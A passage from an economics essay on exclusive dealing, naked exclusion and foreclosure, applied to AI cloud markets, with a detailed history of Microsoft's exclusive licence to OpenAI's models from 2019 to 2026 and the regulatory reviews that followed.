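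With a price of 3/4 and damages of d, the incumbent's expected profit is d − d² + 1/16, which is highest when d is 1/2. At that level, it earns twice as much when the buyer leaves as when the buyer stays. If it set damages of 3/4, no entrant could ever sell, and its profit would be 1/4, the same as without a contract. The Chicago argument therefore still holds for complete exclusion in this example. The incumbent gains only by letting very efficient competitors in and making them pay.

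The result depends on the two parties keeping to their contract. An entrant with a cost of 0.40 can't sell under the contract. But if the incumbent cut the damages to 0.30 and the entrant charged 0.43, the buyer would pay 0.73 in total instead of 0.75, the incumbent would earn 0.30 instead of 0.25, and the entrant would make 0.03. All three would agree to the change. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) shows that allowing renegotiation, with no other change to the model, removes the exclusion. If the seller can also invest in serving the buyer, excessive damages return under some conditions, including that the entrant has market power.

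Many customers are too small for a supplier to renegotiate with each of them. In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017) study break-up fees in such markets and find that an incumbent can profitably use them to keep out a competitor, no matter how much more efficient the competitor is. In their model, banning the fees would help consumers. It would also raise total welfare unless the competitor was only slightly more efficient.

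The minimum payments in AI cloud contracts can have a similar effect. If a developer has agreed to pay a cloud company at least $100 million, running work there costs it nothing extra until it reaches that amount, so another cloud company would have to offer its machines free to win the work. A developer can make such commitments to several cloud companies, as Anthropic has, so the companies that lose out are those that had nothing to offer when it signed.

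### Buyers who cannot coordinate

Other buyers bear the loss in Rasmusen and his co-authors' model of naked exclusion, which means exclusion that nobody defends as efficient. An entrant often needs a minimum number of customers to cover its fixed costs. An incumbent can then keep it out of the whole market by signing up only some of the customers.

Take three buyers like the one in the Chicago example. Each would gain 4 from competition, and each brings the incumbent a profit of 3 at the monopoly price. The entrant needs at least two of them. The incumbent pays two buyers 4 each to sign. One free buyer is too few for the entrant, which stays away, so all three buyers pay the monopoly price. The incumbent collects 9, pays out 8 and keeps 1. The buyers who signed are no worse off, and the third loses 4 without compensation. In general, paying in full is profitable when

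(signatures needed) × (loss per buyer) < (all buyers) × (profit per buyer)

In 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined the model, stressing that the incumbent can make different offers to different buyers, as it does here.

The incumbent may not have to pay 8 if it approaches the buyers one at a time. If the first refuses, the incumbent can still sign the other two for 8 and collect 9, so the refusal doesn't bring the entrant in. The first buyer knows this and will sign for a token payment. The incumbent then needs one more signature. If the second buyer refuses, the incumbent will pay the third 4 to protect the 6 it earns from the two who have not signed. The second buyer therefore also signs for next to nothing, and the incumbent keeps almost all of the 9.

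Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger example in which this works even though paying every signer in full would lose money. There are 100 buyers, each of whom loses 14 from monopoly and brings in 10, and the incumbent needs 90 signatures. Paying 90 buyers 14 each would cost 1,260, against a profit of 1,000. But the incumbent could afford to pay 70 buyers, at a cost of 980. It would then be willing to pay 20 more, at a cost of 280, to protect the 300 it earns from the remaining 30. Because it needs only 20 of those 30, none of them can hold out for payment. Once the buyers work this out, they all sign for nothing.

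When the incumbent approaches all the buyers at once, the outcome depends on what each expects the others to do. A buyer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too. If they all expect the others to refuse, they all refuse, and all are better off than if they had signed. The incumbent can improve its chances by making offers that expire before the buyers can talk to one another.

In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the theory with people in a laboratory. When the seller had to make all buyers the same offer, letting buyers communicate reduced exclusion and led to more generous offers. Among buyers who could communicate, exclusion was more likely when the seller could offer them different terms.

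It is unclear how often naked exclusion happens outside the laboratory. In a reply to Segal and Whinston that reused the title *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) wrote that the facts of the three Supreme Court cases most important to exclusive dealing clearly violate the theory's assumptions. They concluded that their model doesn't support a general ban. VoxEU's *Economic principles for the enforcement of abuse of dominance provisions* argues instead that authorities should presume exclusive dealing is anticompetitive. Such a presumption matters most when evidence is thin, because it makes the dominant firm prove that its contract does no harm.

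Exclusive contracts can limit the growth of a rival that is already in the market, so authorities that look only for firms that never entered will miss some of the harm. White's *Naked Exclusion by a Dominant Supplier* comments on a model of this kind, which does not depend on entry costs or on buyers failing to coordinate. White thinks this situation is often the relevant one in practice.

In AI, the theory of naked exclusion applies better to small customers than to large ones. A new chip designer needs a minimum number of sales to cover its heavy development costs. But the main buyers are a handful of hyperscalers, and one of them may be large enough to keep the newcomer in business alone. Such a buyer can demand the full value of what it gives up by signing an exclusive contract, as in the Chicago argument, or it can design its own chip. Thousands of small companies that build applications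 on AI models lack that power, but most are protected because they pay by the token and have signed no exclusive contract.

### Foreclosure through an input

A firm that controls something its rivals need can also restrict competition by deciding who gets it. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines foreclosure as a firm's use of its power in one market to restrict output in another. In a 1912 American case, a group of railways owned a key bridge over the Mississippi at Saint Louis, along with its approaches and terminal, and shut out competing railways.

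Bork and Posner objected to this theory as well. Passengers buy a single journey, so there is only one monopoly profit to earn, and the owner of the bridge can collect it through a high toll. The owner has no reason to drive out other railways, and may lose money by doing so if they run better trains.

Rey and Tirole accept that there is only one profit but argue that the owner may be unable to collect it without some form of exclusivity. Suppose a technology costs nothing to copy, and two licensees use it to sell identical products. The price per unit is 12 minus the number of units on sale. Revenue is highest at 6 units, which sell for 6 each and bring in 36. The owner would like to sell each licensee the right to supply 3 units, for a fee of 18.

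But once the second licensee has paid, the owner can earn more by secretly letting the first supply 4.5 units. The price drops to 4.5, the first licensee takes in 20.25, and the owner can charge it that much instead of 18. The second licensee takes in only 13.5, less than its fee of 18. A licensee who expects this won't pay 18. Each ends up supplying 4 units at a price of 4, and the owner collects only 32. With ten licensees it would collect about 12.

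If the owner can bind itself to license only one firm, it gets the full 36. Exclusivity here protects the owner's existing monopoly, and customers pay 6 instead of 4. Rey and Tirole add that a law against discrimination can backfire for the same reason. An owner that must offer all licensees the same terms can no longer undercut the first one in secret, which helps it keep the price high.

A supplier that competes with its own customers may also lose them. AT&T made telephone equipment, and in the mid-1990s it was about to compete in telephone service with the regional companies that bought much of that equipment. In 1995 it decided to split off its manufacturing arm. Rey and Tirole attribute the decision partly to the regional companies' fear that the arm would favour AT&T's own service, which might have led them to buy from other manufacturers.

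Several AI developers compete with companies that buy access to their models. Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, for example, competes with tools such as Cursor that use Anthropic's models through its API.

### Slower service instead of refusal

An AI developer need not refuse to sell to its rivals. It can sell them slower responses, lower usage limits or fewer features than its own application gets. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this choice for a single provider that sells access to its model and also has an application of its own. The provider gives its own application better service than its rivals get when

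α × m × s_U × (1 − s_U + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side measures the provider's gain in its own application. Here α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model's service, m is the provider's profit margin on its application, s_U is that application's market share and s is each rival's. The right side measures the API revenue the provider would lose. The price of access is p, the chance that a rival is active is ρ, the quality of service the rival gets is q, and η measures how readily rivals leave when quality falls.

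Suppose α is 0.8, m is 1, the provider's application has 40 per cent of the market and each rival has 10 per cent. The left side is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.224. If p is 0.3, ρ is 0.8, q is 0.8 and η is 0.5, the right side is 0.15, so the provider favours itself. If rivals are twice as quick to leave, the right side rises to 0.30 and the provider no longer favours itself.

The model therefore predicts harm where users care strongly about service quality, the provider earns a lot from its own application, the price of access is low and rivals have no alternative provider. Worse service also gives rivals less reason to improve their own products, which adds to the loss. A gap in service does not prove harm, though, because part of the left side is the ordinary reward for improving one's own product.

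Besanson also ranks real companies and finds the strongest incentives at Google and OpenAI, but the figures behind the ranking don't follow from the formula. The paper defines the gap in service as the formula's left side minus its right side, divided by a cost factor that it sets to 1. For Google it uses an α of 0.8 and an m of 0.4. The terms with market shares can't add up to more than 0.5, so the gap can't exceed 0.16, yet the paper reports 0.27. The ranking therefore needs better support, though the formula is still useful for identifying what matters.

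The economic model also has only one provider, whereas businesses can choose among several. They can leave a provider more easily if they use several AI models at once, as most companies in the Harvard survey did, or use software that sends each request to the most suitable one. Besanson expects the problem to be worst for products that depend heavily on the features of one AI model.

An extension of the model covers providers that start open and later close. Rivals build their products on the provider's AI model while service is equal for all. Suppose they earn 10 a year there and could earn 9 with another provider, but moving would cost them 3. The provider can then let service worsen until they earn only 6 before they have reason to leave. This is Klemperer's pattern of low prices followed by higher ones, except that quality falls instead of prices rising.

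Evidence of such conduct is hard to get. In the spring of 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected the company had moved compute to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage of machines or a change in users' requests would have looked the same from outside. Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Claude Code got better service than competing tools. Besanson proposes that auditors send identical requests through a provider's own application and through its API for several months and compare speed, errors and limits. Some differences would be legitimate, because a company's own application usually has extra instructions and tools.

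A provider can also keep its best model for itself and a few partners while selling everyone else an older one. Besanson considers this a stronger form of foreclosure because competition among generally available models does not erode the advantage. But he accepts that restricted access can be better for society when misuse of the model could cause serious harm.

### Exclusivity that protects an investment

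Some investments would not happen without a promise of exclusivity. Suppose a cloud company can build a data centre to one developer's design for $60 million. The developer agrees to pay $80 million to use it, but no other customer would pay more than $30 million. Once the data centre is built, the developer can threaten to take its work elsewhere and offer only $31 million. The cloud company will do better to accept than to find another customer, but it loses $29 million. Economists call this hold-up. A cloud company that expects it won't build unless the developer first gives up the right to go elsewhere.

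The same reasoning can justify an exclusive promise by a technology's owner. A company may spend heavily on building products around a new technology only if the owner promises not to license it to competitors who would benefit from that work without paying for it. Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley (2013), in *Exclusive Dealing*, report that antitrust scholars have accepted Bork's basic ideas and added to his list of ways exclusive contracts can be efficient. They also find some models of how these contracts cause harm plausible.

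The strength of this defence depends on how much the investment would be worth to anyone else. It is weak for ordinary data-centre capacity, which a cloud company can rent to other customers, as one company in the FTC staff's study noted about its own partnership. It is stronger for chips or buildings that suit only one developer. Even then, a minimum payment protects the cloud company's money without stopping the developer from using other clouds, so an exclusive contract needs some further justification, such as technical secrets shared by the two companies.

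### Why owners give exclusivity up

When a developer licenses its model exclusively to one cloud company, some customers of other clouds will switch to get the model, but others will stay and use a competing one. Suppose exclusivity brings the cloud company $20 million a year in extra profit and costs the developer $30 million a year in profit on lost sales. Both will be better off if the developer pays the cloud company $25 million a year to end it. The Chicago argument works well for explaining why exclusivity ends, because the two companies that can change the contract bear its main costs.

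Competition from other developers makes this trade more likely. As rival models improve, fewer customers will switch clouds to get the exclusive model, so exclusivity is worth less to the licensee. It also costs the developer more sales, because more customers on other clouds find a good substitute. Both effects are relevant to Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, which lasted from 2019 to 2026. Competition does not weaken an Aghion-Bolton contract in the same way, because a competitor with no say in the contract bears its cost.

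Owners sometimes go further and help a competitor supply the same product, which engineers call second-sourcing. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini gave one explanation in 1988. A buyer who designs its products around a supplier's chip must spend money first, and the supplier can then raise the price. Suppose each chip costs 2 to make, the buyer must spend 4 per chip on design, and the finished product is worth 10. Once the design was complete, a sole supplier could charge nearly 10, leaving the buyer with a loss of almost 4. A buyer who expects this never starts, so the supplier sells nothing.

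Now suppose the supplier licenses a second manufacturer for a royalty of 2 per chip. Competition between the two pushes the price down to 4, which covers the cost and the royalty. The buyer spends 8 in all and gains 2. The supplier earns 2 on every chip, whichever company makes it.

A long-term contract with a fixed price could give the buyer similar protection, but only for what the contract can specify. Andrea Shepard argued in 1987 that licensing a competitor also commits a supplier to good quality, including prompt delivery, because buyers who get poor service can switch to the competitor.

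Whether an owner gains from licensing more firms depends on who has to invest before the owner can take advantage of them. In Rey and Tirole's example, an owner earns less when it licenses more firms. Licensees there pay in advance for the right to sell, so they want the owner to keep others out. With second-sourcing, customers have to invest in adopting the product first, so they want the owner to let other suppliers in. An owner that needs both licensees and customers to invest can't fully reassure either.

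IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981, is the best-known case of second-sourcing. IBM chose an Intel processor for it but did not want to depend on a single manufacturer. Intel was much smaller than IBM at the time and had strong competitors, so it had good reason to agree to a second manufacturer. In 1982 Intel signed an agreement that made AMD a second source for its processors.

By the time Intel introduced its 386 processor in 1985, a lot of software ran only on its designs, and other computer makers were selling machines compatible with IBM's. Intel no longer needed a second source to win customers, and it did not license the 386 to AMD. AMD took the dispute to arbitration and eventually won, but it could not sell its own version of the chip until 1991.

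## Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI started with Microsoft as its only cloud provider and only outside licensee, but by the end of 2026 Amazon and Google were also selling its models. Intel did the opposite, giving its early customers a second supplier and stopping once they depended on its chips.

Over those seven years, "exclusive" could refer to the right to supply OpenAI's computing, to use its technology in other products, or to sell its models through a cloud. The table shows the status of each right after each change of terms. Azure is Microsoft's cloud.

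| From | Who could supply OpenAI's computing | Microsoft's right to the technology | Where customers could buy the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft | Preferred partner for selling it | Not yet on sale |
| September 2020 | Microsoft | Exclusive licence to GPT-3 | OpenAI's API, running on Azure |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | Use in Microsoft's own products | OpenAI's API and Azure's catalogue, both running on Azure |
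| January 2025 | Others, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | Same, to 2030 | Same |
| October 2025 | Anyone | Exclusive until AGI; access to 2032 | Same until AGI, with exceptions |
| April 2026 | Anyone | Non-exclusive, to 2032 | Any cloud, but Azure first |

When the partnership began, OpenAI (2019) described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract has its own definition of AGI.

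### From exclusive computing to an exclusive licence

In 2019 OpenAI was a research organisation that needed a lot of money for compute. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for it but would have changed the organisation's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its "preferred partner" for selling the technology. Only the computing was exclusive at this stage, since "preferred" does not rule out other partners. Microsoft (2019) also announced that OpenAI would move its existing services to Azure.

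OpenAI was slow to move to Azure. FTC staff found a change to its public code with the note "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months after the deal. By then Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which Microsoft ranked among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines. This promise bound Microsoft to reserve a scarce machine for one customer, the kind of specialised investment that can justify asking for exclusivity in return.

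In September 2020, Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, with 175 billion parameters. The licence gave Microsoft rights to the underlying model, so it could build GPT-3 into its own products and services. OpenAI (2020) told developers that they could keep using GPT-3 through its API, but rival cloud companies could not obtain the model for their own catalogues. The API also ran on Azure, so even customers who never dealt with Microsoft were using its machines.

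Microsoft invested again in 2021 and for a third time in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The companies described the 2023 investment as multibillion-dollar, and Tanna (2026) put it at $10 billion. Under its terms, Azure would remain the exclusive provider for OpenAI's research, products and API services (Microsoft, 2023; OpenAI, 2023), and each company could sell the resulting technology independently (Microsoft, 2023).

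Microsoft's position was strongest at this point. Customers could buy access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI or from Azure, and their requests went to Microsoft's data centres either way. The licence also protected Microsoft if OpenAI failed. In November 2023, during the turmoil after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

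### Looser terms in 2025

Microsoft's exclusivity weakened first in computing. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The API remained exclusive to Azure, and Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2030.

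By July 2025 OpenAI was adding Google's cloud to run ChatGPT and its API in several countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*. It already had deals with Oracle and the GPU rental company CoreWeave. None of these suppliers gained the right to sell OpenAI's models to their own customers.

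In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's support to do this, and the two companies renegotiated their whole contract. The terms OpenAI (2025) published gave Microsoft a stake of about 27 per cent, worth some $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI ends Microsoft exclusivity; frees path for Amazon, Google deals*, Microsoft had invested $13 billion since 2019, so on paper the investment had grown about tenfold. In exchange for OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had in effect let it veto new suppliers.

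Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to the technology, and Azure its exclusive rights to the API, until OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts now had to verify the declaration. Without the panel, OpenAI could have tried to end the exclusivity by its own declaration. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay within a compute limit far above what developers were using to train leading models.

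The contract also had new exceptions that let OpenAI release some open-weight models, sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and develop products jointly with other companies. Jointly developed APIs had to run on Azure, while other joint products could run anywhere, a distinction that soon caused trouble.

### The dispute over Amazon

Six days after the October announcement, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) over seven years (OpenAI, 2025). The order covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Microsoft had no grounds to object, because OpenAI was only buying computing capacity.

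On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its AWS order and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS would become the only outside cloud allowed to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run teams of AI agents. The two companies would also build a "stateful runtime environment" that includes OpenAI's models for Amazon's customers.

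The word "stateful" mattered because Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless APIs. A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so each request must carry everything the model needs, whereas a stateful environment keeps an agent's memory, tools and permissions from one step to the next. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement the same day that Azure would host every stateless call to OpenAI's models, including calls that arose from work with Amazon. Frontier would also stay on Azure, so Amazon would be selling a product that ran on its rival's machines.

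Whether Amazon's planned product respected the contract depended on where the model ran. An agent calls a model many times, and each call looks much like a stateless request. If the memory sat on Amazon's servers but the model calls went to Azure, the companies could argue that they had kept to the terms. If the model also ran on Amazon's servers, Microsoft could argue that they had only wrapped an API in another product. Tanna, citing the Financial Times in March, wrote that Microsoft's executives did not think the approach was feasible and believed it violated at least the spirit of the agreement. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper.

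BTW Media's *Microsoft weighs legal challenge over Amazon OpenAI cloud deal* found no public record of a lawsuit. It also notes that the $50 billion often described as the value of the disputed cloud contract was Amazon's investment in OpenAI. That investment gave OpenAI a strong reason to settle because, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, Amazon's obligation to invest the remaining $35 billion would lapse if the cloud partnership ended.

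### The amendment of April 2026 and what Microsoft kept

The companies settled on 27 April 2026 by amending their agreement. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling the models. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total that neither company has disclosed. Reuters puts that share at 20 per cent.

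Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, thought the amendment mostly approved what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with Amazon and Google. This was true of OpenAI's computing supply but not of its model sales. Since 2025, AWS had offered only OpenAI's open-weight models in its Bedrock catalogue. The day after the amendment, OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview of its models on AWS, along with its programming agent Codex and the agent service the two companies had planned in February. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reported that GPT-5.4 was available immediately. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 went on wider sale there in June. Amazon (2026) later offered the newer GPT-5.6 models at OpenAI's own prices and counted purchases toward customers' existing AWS spending commitments.

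On 21 October, Google and OpenAI announced that Google Cloud would also sell OpenAI's models. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) described a private preview for selected business customers with three models, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable. These models compete directly with Google's own Gemini models. Customers can switch between OpenAI's models and Gemini on one bill, and a single monthly spending commitment gives them lower prices across several developers' models.

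Microsoft kept a good deal:

- a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, which it can use in its own software
- its shareholding, although new investors' money will have reduced the 27 per cent unless Microsoft invested too
- OpenAI's promise to buy at least $250 billion of Azure services
- the capped revenue share until 2030
- the right to have new OpenAI products first on Azure, unless it cannot and chooses not to support what they need

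Azure's head start looks modest, because a few days or weeks matter little to a company that takes months to choose a supplier. Microsoft introduced the model on Azure through a limited-access programme, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a launch date of 8 September 2026, and the model was generally available on Amazon Bedrock before the end of that month, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

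### What the FTC's staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. Its staff had the companies' documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. The sums below come from public reporting that the staff collected.

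| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The cloud companies' investments gave them equity or a right to profits. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. The New York Times, citing court filings, reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic and could own no more than 15 per cent. Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were reportedly capped at $92 billion at the time of the study. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat as antitrust authorities looked more closely at the partnership. The partnerships also included revenue sharing.

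FTC staff called the required cloud spending "circular" because part of the investment came back to the investor as sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the company's servers, and those servers cost $2.5 billion to provide. If the developer fails and its shares become worthless, the cloud company loses $2.5 billion instead of $4 billion. One of the companies told the public that a separate team had negotiated the spending, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the spending and the investment as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment as the first reason for its partnership.

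Microsoft's exclusivity was public and covered all of OpenAI's computing. The terms requiring parity with other clouds or the developer's own API were confidential, and the staff do not say which companies had them.

Developers had both contractual and technical reasons to stay with their cloud company. They owed it minimum payments, and some also expected it to invest in them again. Developers could only rent Amazon's and Google's own chips, so one that had built its models around them would have to change chips when it changed clouds. Amazon's Neuron software works only with Amazon's chips, just as CUDA works only with Nvidia's. Moving a large store of training data can also incur a transfer fee.

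OpenAI's slow move to Azure is the best measure of the technical part of lock-in, because OpenAI had strong reasons to finish quickly and was then a far smaller organisation. Its later history suggests that a developer can add clouds more quickly than it can replace one. In 2025 it started running work at Google and Amazon without leaving Azure, which also spread its risk. But its promise to use two gigawatts of Trainium chips will tie some of that work to Amazon in the way the staff described.

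The partnerships also gave cloud companies information about their competitors. At least one received weekly revenue trends from its partner, and one planned to train its own models on the partner's outputs. Another expected to learn years in advance what AI developers would need from a data centre.

#### What has changed since September 2024

Microsoft's exclusivity, the clearest restriction in the staff's study, has ended. Each big cloud company now deals with several developers instead of being paired with one. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which also buys computing from Microsoft.

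Required spending, by contrast, has risen. Anthropic, which had promised Amazon $4 billion and Google $3 billion, has now committed more than $100 billion to each. OpenAI has committed $250 billion to Azure and $138 billion to Amazon. The commitments cover different periods and all the businesses have grown, so these figures do not mean that the developers are dozens of times more dependent. But developers are now tied to their clouds mostly by minimum payments instead of bans on using others. A minimum payment does less to keep out a rival cloud if the developer is growing quickly, because the rival can compete for all spending above the minimum.

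#### The commissioners disagree

All five FTC commissioners voted to release the report in January 2025. Two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, accepted the report's account of the contracts but dissented from its fifth section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which Ferguson joined, Holyoak argued that the agency should act "circumspectly" to keep the United States ahead in AI. She also wanted to know whether agreements between these companies might restrict speech. Lina Khan, then the agency's Democratic chair, said the report showed how such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

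Holyoak's short statement does not contest any particular finding in the fifth section. Staff described the section's contents as areas to watch and wrote that a full analysis would need evidence from companies outside the study. They worried, among other things, that exclusivity could stop a developer from adding computing from another cloud. Microsoft relaxed that restriction for OpenAI four days after the date of Holyoak's statement. This gives both sides a little support, because the restriction mattered enough for OpenAI to want it changed, but the companies changed it without an order. Ferguson became chairman that week, and the new leadership had already declined to endorse the staff's concerns.

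### What British and EU authorities decided

Authorities in Britain and the EU reviewed the same partnerships under merger law to determine whether one company had gained control or influence over another. British law recognises three levels of control, which are "material influence", control of a company's policy in practice, and outright ownership. Moving up a level can count as a merger. In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, taking recent changes in the partnership into account, decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control its commercial policy, so there was no new merger to review.

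The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had already dropped its reviews of Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. It did not believe that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic. It lacked jurisdiction over the Amazon partnership because Anthropic's British sales were too small and the companies' combined share of supply was too low.

The European Commission came to a similar view. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so the merger rules did not apply. She added that the Commission had sent more questions about whether certain exclusivity clauses could harm competitors.

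None of these decisions cleared the exclusive licence. A contract can shut competitors out of an important input without giving anyone control of the company that makes it, so merger review is a poor way to judge one. Rules against anticompetitive agreements or abuse of dominance fit better, but they require an authority to define a market and show harm, which would have been difficult when rivals to GPT-4 were appearing every month or two.

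### Did the licence shape the industry?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) credits the exclusivity with boosting Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom. Microsoft's results are consistent with this, but the effect is smaller than it first appears. Microsoft told investors that Azure and its related cloud services grew 29 per cent in both the quarter to September 2023 and the quarter to June 2024. AI services contributed about 3 percentage points of that growth in the earlier quarter and 8 in the later one, so the contribution from other services fell from about 26 points to 21. AI may have made up for a slowdown that would have happened anyway, or customers may have moved money to AI from other Azure services.

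Those AI services also included more than OpenAI's models, and Microsoft would have sold many of the same models under an ordinary licence. Exclusivity added only the business of customers who would otherwise have bought the models on another cloud. Nobody has published a figure for that business, and Microsoft could have served only a limited number of those customers. Its executives told investors in July 2024 that they were short of AI capacity.

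The licence may also be one reason rival clouds backed Anthropic. Amazon announced its partnership with Anthropic in September 2023, eight months after Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI, and Google promised up to $2 billion the following month. A cloud company that could not get OpenAI's models needed another strong developer's models for its catalogue. This explanation fits Amazon better than Google, which was developing its own frontier models. The FTC's documents also point to motives that would have existed without Microsoft's licence. One cloud company wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips, and another saw its partnership as a bridge until its own models were competitive.

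If exclusivity pushed Amazon towards Anthropic, it helped create the competitor that later made exclusivity expensive for OpenAI. Amazon's and Google's clouds brought in 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*.

The licence seems to have delayed Microsoft's development of its own models, but did not prevent it. At first, Microsoft had little reason to train its own models because it had rights to OpenAI's best ones. FTC staff quote executives at an unnamed cloud company who agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a partner. Microsoft started to hedge in March 2024, when it hired Inflection's chief executive to run a new consumer AI division. The October 2025 contract expressly permitted Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, so the earlier terms had presumably limited it. Reuters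 reported that by April 2026 Microsoft was developing its own models and offering Anthropic's in its Copilot assistant for businesses.

### Why exclusivity ended

#### Scarce capacity

OpenAI needed more machines than Microsoft would supply. FTC staff cite an October 2024 article in The Information about OpenAI's leaders complaining that Microsoft was too slow to provide servers. The Decoder linked the July 2025 Google deal to growing demand for GPUs. This need for machines explains the changes of January and October 2025 well, but it cannot explain the April 2026 amendment by itself, because by then OpenAI had been free to buy computing anywhere for six months.

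Capacity still had some influence on the final step. When Amazon sells an OpenAI model from its own data centres, Microsoft does not have to build the capacity to run it. Analysts at Barclays saw this as a benefit for Microsoft, which could spend the money it saved on Copilot and other cloud customers.

#### Customers on other clouds

Suppose a company has committed to spend $10 million this year on Amazon's cloud but is on course to use only $8 million. It can spend the remaining $2 million on Anthropic's models through Bedrock at no extra cost. Before April 2026, buying the same amount from OpenAI would have meant spending another $2 million, signing another contract and getting its security staff to approve sending data to another company. OpenAI's model would have had to be much better to justify that.

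OpenAI complained of this in an internal memo that CNBC reported in April 2026, calling Microsoft's partnership foundational but saying that it had limited OpenAI's reach among large businesses. OpenAI wrote the memo during a negotiation and shortly before a planned stock-market listing, so it had reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic's revenue from Amazon and Google is independent evidence that a developer could sell a great deal through them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, considered the new terms essential to OpenAI's success with business customers.

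#### Narrowing leads

Companies' contracts with Amazon's cloud cannot alone explain why exclusivity ended in 2026, because many companies were already tied to Amazon when OpenAI granted the exclusive licence in 2020 and when it renewed its exclusive commitment to Azure in 2023. The alternatives to OpenAI's models had since improved. In 2023, a company that wanted the best language model had reason to go to Azure for it. By late 2024, many developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, and a customer could use one of their models without leaving Amazon's cloud.

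Exclusivity was therefore costing OpenAI more while benefiting Microsoft less. Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models is good evidence that it no longer regarded OpenAI's as irreplaceable. Of the four explanations, OpenAI's loss of sales on other clouds, made worse by the narrowing lead, best fits the timing and content of the amendment.

OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft's money. In 2019 and 2023 it had accepted exclusivity along with investments it badly needed. In February 2026 it raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

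#### Antitrust pressure

Ending the exclusivity may have helped Microsoft against antitrust scrutiny in Britain, the United States and Europe, as Reuters suggested, but this doesn't explain the timing well. The British and EU merger reviews had closed more than a year earlier without requiring any change. Scrutiny probably did influence smaller matters, such as Microsoft's seat on OpenAI's board.

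#### What Microsoft got in return

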